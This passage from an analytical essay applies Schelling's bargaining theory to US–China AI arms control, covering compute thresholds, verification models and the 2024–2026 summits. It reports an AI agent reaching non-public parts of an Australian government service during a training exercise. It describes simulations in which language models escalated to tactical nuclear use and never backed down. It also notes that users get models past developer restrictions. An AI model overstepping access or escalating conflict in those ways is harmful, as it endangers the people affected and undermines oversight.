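**A compute threshold** would cap the number of calculations used to train a model. It is attractive because outsiders can at least ask how big a project is. But the limit is a matter of degree, like a ceiling on the size of nuclear weapons, and no number is the obvious place to set it, since 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations are equally round. Large data centres are visible from outside, which helps with monitoring, but satellite images don't show how many calculations a particular training run used.

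A fixed threshold also loses its effect as researchers learn to get more from the same computing power. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training efficiency triples every year. A run at the threshold would then do three times as much useful work after one year and nine times as much after two. To keep the original restraint, governments would have to lower the cap at the same rate:

| Years after the agreement | Useful work at a fixed cap of 10²⁶ | Cap needed to keep the original restraint |
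|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time the original | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

If efficiency only doubled each year, the same run would still do four times as much after two years. The numbers in the last column also stop being round, so none of them stands out as the next place to stop. The nuclear precedent grew stronger with each year that passed without a breach, but a compute threshold could restrain two governments less and less even if both kept to it.

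**A ban on AI systems that build their successors** targets the process that worries Hendrycks and colleagues most. Companies already use AI to help with AI research, so governments would have to decide how much human involvement is enough. That makes the limit a matter of degree, although it sounds like a difference in kind. A rule that a person must approve each new design would permit almost anything if the person approved designs without understanding them. The ban could take several forms, none as simple as Schelling's example of "no gas".

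A breach would happen inside data centres, probably on the same chips that do permitted work. Unless inspectors could see what the systems were doing, a government would learn of a breach mainly from spies or from a sudden improvement in its rival's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to detect and disrupt it. MIRI cites others who find it plausible that the process would go too fast for that.

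**A ban on superintelligence** has the clearest purpose. Like "no gas", "no superintelligence" is a unique limit, and people can understand it without a technical annex. But nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. With gas, each side could also make its restraint depend on the other's, because a country attacked with gas could use gas in return. If the warnings about dominance are right, a ban on superintelligence can't work that way, because the first breach might leave the other side unable to respond.

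Governments would therefore have to act on earlier signs, and the ban would need a second, more visible limit. MIRI suggests limiting the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. Factories and very large data centres are easier to see than a model's abilities, although such a limit would also delay useful AI. The two governments would have to choose a permitted quantity of chips or computing power. It is hard to imagine them arriving at the same figure by silently observing each other, whereas both armies could settle on a river that way.

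### Proving compliance

If tacit limits aren't enough, the two governments need inspections or some other way to check compliance. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without seeing enough to threaten the inspected country's security. An inspector who checks that a country lacks one weapon may learn which others it has. Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this trade-off to AI in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept that controlling AI in general would probably fail, because civilian and military systems are nearly indistinguishable and both will be widely used.

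They think superintelligence may be easier to control. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which other states can observe, and no economy would depend on superintelligence until the project succeeded. Governments could protect other secrets by keeping the computers that train such systems away from those that run military AI. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better methods greatly reduced the computing power required. Ordinary commercial work may also lead to superintelligence, in which case inspectors would have no separate project to look for.

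Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a less hopeful case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others. They place AI in an arms-control "dead zone", where checking compliance would mean intruding into both military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance through special hardware or verifiable markings. The cartel would create the visible difference in kind that Schelling's negotiators had to find in the situation. It would do less to restrain a company whose civilian models were approaching superintelligence.

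How much verification an agreement needs depends on what each government would do unobserved. Katzke and Futerman assume that each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Rough verification might then be enough. This conclusion depends on the low payoff they give to racing alone, which reflects the dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny at home. A leader who discounted those dangers would need to be much more confident that the rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman cite Schelling once, on nuclear deterrence, and don't take this argument from him.

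The economist Li Gan assumes a stronger temptation to cheat in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. They also keep adding computing power, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to catch up. The follower needs 12 months to overtake the paused leader if it cheats at the beginning, 8.6 months if it cheats after one year and 5.7 months after two. Over those two years, the visible gap between the countries' AI stays the same, but the time to respond falls by more than half.

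In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from a mutual race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival fails to answer in time. If the rival detects the advance in time, it resumes its own development and the cheater gets only 1.0. A 32 percent chance of timely detection removes the temptation to cheat, since cheating then yields about 2.5 on average, no more than complying. But as the time to respond shrinks, maintaining that chance requires more intensive monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by not racing.

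The agreement remains worth keeping until month 18.9. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, it lasts until month 25.5, and if monitoring costs half as much, until month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The more reliable finding is that a pause becomes harder to enforce as both sides add computing power, even if neither cheats.

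Closer rivals have less time to reach a workable agreement. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. The two countries could not sustain any agreement at the original monitoring cost, though they could start one at half that cost. This is a problem for Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a five-year pause beginning in 2035, and it strengthens MIRI's case for limiting chips as well as models. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the last workable date for an agreement comes earlier, at month 10.9, so slower growth should give inspectors more time.

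Gan cites *Arms and Influence* on the difference between a usable threat and one a government would never carry out, and Schelling and Halperin on arms control between enemies. The threat in Gan's model is to resume development, and it is usable because resuming gives the injured country a payoff of 1.0, while continuing to wait gives it 0.6. Resuming is also a reply in kind, which Schelling thought easier for an enemy to understand, whereas sabotage under MAIM would answer a research project with an attack.

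### How a leading state could reassure its rival

A rival might attack an American AI project because it fears what the United States would do with the result. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) therefore ask how Washington could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Such a promise would limit how the United States uses AI without limiting its development. They draw on Schelling's paradox that a government can sometimes gain influence over an opponent by giving up some of its own freedom to act. They also follow him in treating assurance as half of deterrence, since an opponent has to believe that cooperating will keep it safe.

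Overwhelming power would make the promise hard to believe. The gains from breaking it might exceed any ordinary penalty, and other governments might no longer be strong enough to impose one. Leaders also change, and the same leader may want different things after gaining such power. Spending money to demonstrate good intentions doesn't make the promise more believable, because an aggressive government would spend it just as willingly. That government has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until its AI is ready.

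Patell and Guest look instead for measures that would mainly penalize a government that breaks its word. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, which would make a sudden change of policy politically harder. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. But users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and a rival would have to verify that no unrestricted model existed elsewhere. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States might try to retake the chips by force, but it would then have to act against the host and its main target at the same time.

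They conclude that reassurance would be very difficult if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and meant to use it. They think reassurance would be more feasible if the rival doubted that AI could give any country such power, or that Washington would abuse it. The United States would then only need to make waiting seem less dangerous than starting a war.

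## US–China agreements and restraint on AI

Schelling and Morton Halperin thought enemies could make waiting safer for each other without signing anything. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), they defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its violence if it comes, or lowers the cost of preparing for it. A treaty fits this definition, but so does a telephone line between two capitals, or a government's decision not to build a weapon as long as its rival doesn't either.

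The United States and China have begun to cooperate on AI in this sense. They have declared that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and have agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents have also agreed on human control of other major military decisions. Neither government has agreed to slow its own AI development.

### Lima and Washington

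Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in the nuclear declaration, made in Lima in November 2024, that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese and American summaries of the meeting matched on this point. The declaration included no way to check compliance, and it required little change from either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. But any later move towards automated launch would break a public commitment.

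AI next came up in trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported an exchange between the two countries' trade negotiators in September 2026, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. At the end of the visit each government published its own list of results. The American list is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two passages are nearly identical except for these points:

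| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | risks and benefits related to SI | risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

President Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean AI in general. The American name for the talks therefore doesn't limit them to AI that far exceeds human abilities. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text doesn't use it. This difference is harmless while the two sides are only exchanging views, but it would matter if they tried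 to write a limit on "SI". One government might take the limit to cover all advanced AI, and the other only systems that nobody has built yet.

The channel is the more practical of the two results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said in November that it would let either country promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. Schelling wanted governments to settle beforehand who would send such messages and on whose authority. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public answer to those questions in mid-November, or to which incidents would count and how a government should respond to a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake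 a technical failure for an attack.

Such a failure has already happened to a third country. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an AI agent from the American company OpenAI got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or espionage. A message from Washington could help, but a government that had ordered the intrusion would also have reason to send one. Beijing would be more likely to believe the message if earlier warnings had proved accurate, which is a reason to use the channel for small incidents before a large one occurs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make the case for regular contact in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

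The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum may be as useful as the AI channel, because soldiers would probably be the first to see an AI-controlled drone or ship behave strangely near the other side's forces.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Bessent called the agreement a major achievement of the trip and said it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

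The Chinese account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents the statement as Xi's view, not as something the two men agreed on. The only agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), doesn't mention military AI either. In it, Trump proposes more cooperation in "super intelligence", farm products and energy, while Xi uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

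Trump's descriptions were looser than Bessent's. He told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulations that tried to suppress the technology. A day later he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). At the end of November, the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) still noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

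Xi may well have agreed to everything Bessent described, since governments often leave private assurances out of their summaries. But a limit depends on each side knowing what the other expects. Both governments published the commitment in Lima, while only Washington did after Shenzhen. A Chinese commander who read Beijing's account would therefore not learn of any rule about major military operations.

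It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced a date. The leaders themselves discussed AI, but neither of Xinhua's reports mentions a session of the dialogue.

### Does human control work as a limit?

The four questions drawn from Schelling help show why the answer is different for nuclear weapons than for everything else. Human control over nuclear launch is a difference in kind, because either a person or a machine decides. The distinction is less absolute than it looks, since an AI system could sort the warning data, rank the options and recommend one, leaving a president a few minutes to approve it. Such a launch would comply with the Lima declaration. Still, everybody can understand the rule that a human decides, and no other line is as obvious.

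"Major" military decisions have no such boundary. Sinking an aircraft carrier is major and shooting down a small drone probably isn't, but there are many steps between them, and the two governments could set the threshold at different points. Bessent's remark contains two limits, one requiring human involvement in *any* military decision and the other forbidding autonomy only in *major* actions. The first covers far more decisions but may require very little, since an officer who switches on a defensive system in the morning has been involved in whatever it shoots down that afternoon. The Chinese phrase about keeping AI under human control could mean either limit or something else.

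A breach would be very hard to detect. Soldiers notice gas, and radar can track a bomber that crosses the Yalu, but a missile looks the same in flight whether an officer or a computer launched it. Inspectors would have to examine the command systems that a country guards most closely, and a later software change could make their findings obsolete. Suspicion might do as much damage as a breach. If Beijing came to believe that American forces had handed decisions to machines to react faster, it might do the same, and Washington could then cite the Chinese systems as justification.

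There is also no good way to answer a breach in kind, as there was with gas. If one government automated launch and the other responded by doing the same, accidental war would become more likely for both countries, and the offender would face no other penalty.

These weaknesses may matter less for nuclear weapons, because no leader wants to lose the power to decide on nuclear war to a machine or a general. Human control of nuclear launch resembles the limit on gas, which Legro thinks lasted partly because officers disliked the weapon anyway. Conventional war may be different, since commanders facing swarms of fast drones will want systems that don't wait for permission. On Legro's evidence, a vague limit that soldiers find inconvenient is unlikely to last long.

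Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, tested how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), whose title borrows from Schelling, three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but no model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under severe pressure. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance.

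It is unfair to compare the models with people in real crises, who have left nuclear weapons unused since 1945, because the models had no cities to lose and may have treated the exercise as a game. Human players also behave more recklessly in simulations than leaders do in office. All three models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The study is better evidence for the narrower point that the nuclear taboo didn't restrain the models, even though their training data surely included a great deal about it. The precedent that Schelling described works on people because they fear what would follow if they broke it, and a model that can explain the precedent may not have that fear.

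### Chips, rare earths and the Busan truce

The two governments have bargained much harder over the materials and machines that AI requires. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In Schelling's terms this is closer to seizing ground than to coercion, because it denies China the chips whether or not Beijing changes its policy. China's controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, work by hurting American factories until Washington gives something up. China gains little directly from refusing to sell the metals.

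Both sides escalated in the autumn of 2025. Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed Chinese companies. Beijing responded in October with far broader controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Each had shown how much it could hurt the other. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to a truce.

Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported that the United States held back the blacklist rule and its higher tariffs until November 10, 2026, and suspended trade actions against Chinese shipbuilding. The two governments described China's side of the deal differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths.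 Beijing said only that it would suspend the October measures for a year, which left its earlier licensing rules in place. Eleven months later, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that American officials were still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels".

The truce survived this disagreement. At the September summit the two presidents extended it by two months, to January 2027, and in Shenzhen they agreed to maintain it. They kept the main terms unchanged, as Schelling's theory would predict. To replace the truce, negotiators would have had to decide how many tons of rare earths a suspended blacklist rule was worth, a question with no obvious answer. Keeping the existing terms avoided that calculation, and each side could expect the other to see the same advantage.

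Fear of another round explains the truce at least as well as the status quo does. The two explanations are compatible, since the memory of October 2025 gave both governments a reason to stop and the status quo was an available stopping point. But the truce is weak evidence for tacit bargaining, because the two sides exerted pressure through their actions, then settled the terms in ordinary negotiations and published them.

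On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The presidents kept the truce anyway. Either both governments regard chip controls as outside the truce, or Beijing considered this step too small to be worth a new trade war. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and perhaps some officials can't either. Washington has changed its limit on chips repeatedly. It tightened the limit in 2023, then allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in December 2025. A limit based on a chip's performance has no natural stopping point, so Beijing can't know whether the latest change is the last. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could test the limits of the détente.

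The truce limits how each country damages the other's industries. It doesn't restrain AI itself, and neither government gave up any AI project to get it. The chip controls slow China's AI development, but only the United States wants them, so they aren't a limit that both sides observe.

### The dispute over formal arms control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI and argued that it would require cooperation with China. He also warned that China must not become the dominant AI power. Both governments at first treated restraint as a trick. Trump dismissed the fears behind it as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Each government thus thought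 a slowdown would favour the other, and they can't both be right. This matters because, as the experiments on unequal prizes suggest, people coordinate poorly when each expects to come off worse under the other's preferred outcome.

Two opponents of AI arms control, Dodge and Hochberg, argue that China would cheat and that AI is a general capability rather than a weapon. The second argument is strong against a cap on AI development. Governments can count missiles without interfering with the rest of the economy, but hospitals and banks use the same models and chips as armies. The argument is much weaker against limits on use. A chemical industry is also a general capability, yet Germany and Britain kept theirs running throughout the Second World War without using gas on each other. A rule about who decides on a nuclear launch doesn't require anyone to define or count AI systems.

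How much cheating matters also depends on the agreement. A government that breaks a secret promise to pause could gain a decisive lead, but one that fails to report an accident through the incident channel gains much less and leaves the other side roughly where it would have been without the channel.

McGuire favours narrow talks, with the United States keeping up its pressure on China throughout. This fits what Washington did in November, when it restricted chips and discussed guardrails in the same week. Pressure can give Beijing a reason to negotiate, but by Schelling's account the side under pressure also has to believe that giving in will bring relief. If Washington means to keep tightening chip controls whatever China does, the controls may still slow China down, but they can't win any concession on AI safety. Xi has objected to the approach itself. In Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026),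 the Chinese account of the September talks, he says the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wants talks on the pace of AI development. Some Chinese scholars speak in similar terms. Diao Daming of Renmin University told Chinese state radio that both countries, as major AI powers, have the ability and the responsibility to manage the pace and direction of AI's development (总台环球资讯广播, *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心*, 2026). He also said that their dialogue could lead global governance. Officials have been more careful. In his published remarks from September and November, Xi mentions misuse, safety risks and human control, but not pace.

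The Chinese foreign ministry also doesn't want the talks with Washington to replace wider ones. Asked whether the new dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel and is also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Two countries could agree on a limit to the pace of development more easily than nearly two hundred could, and at present only the United States and China are close enough to the frontier for their restraint to make much difference. But an agreement on pace would face all the problems of a compute threshold, and neither president has publicly said he wants one.
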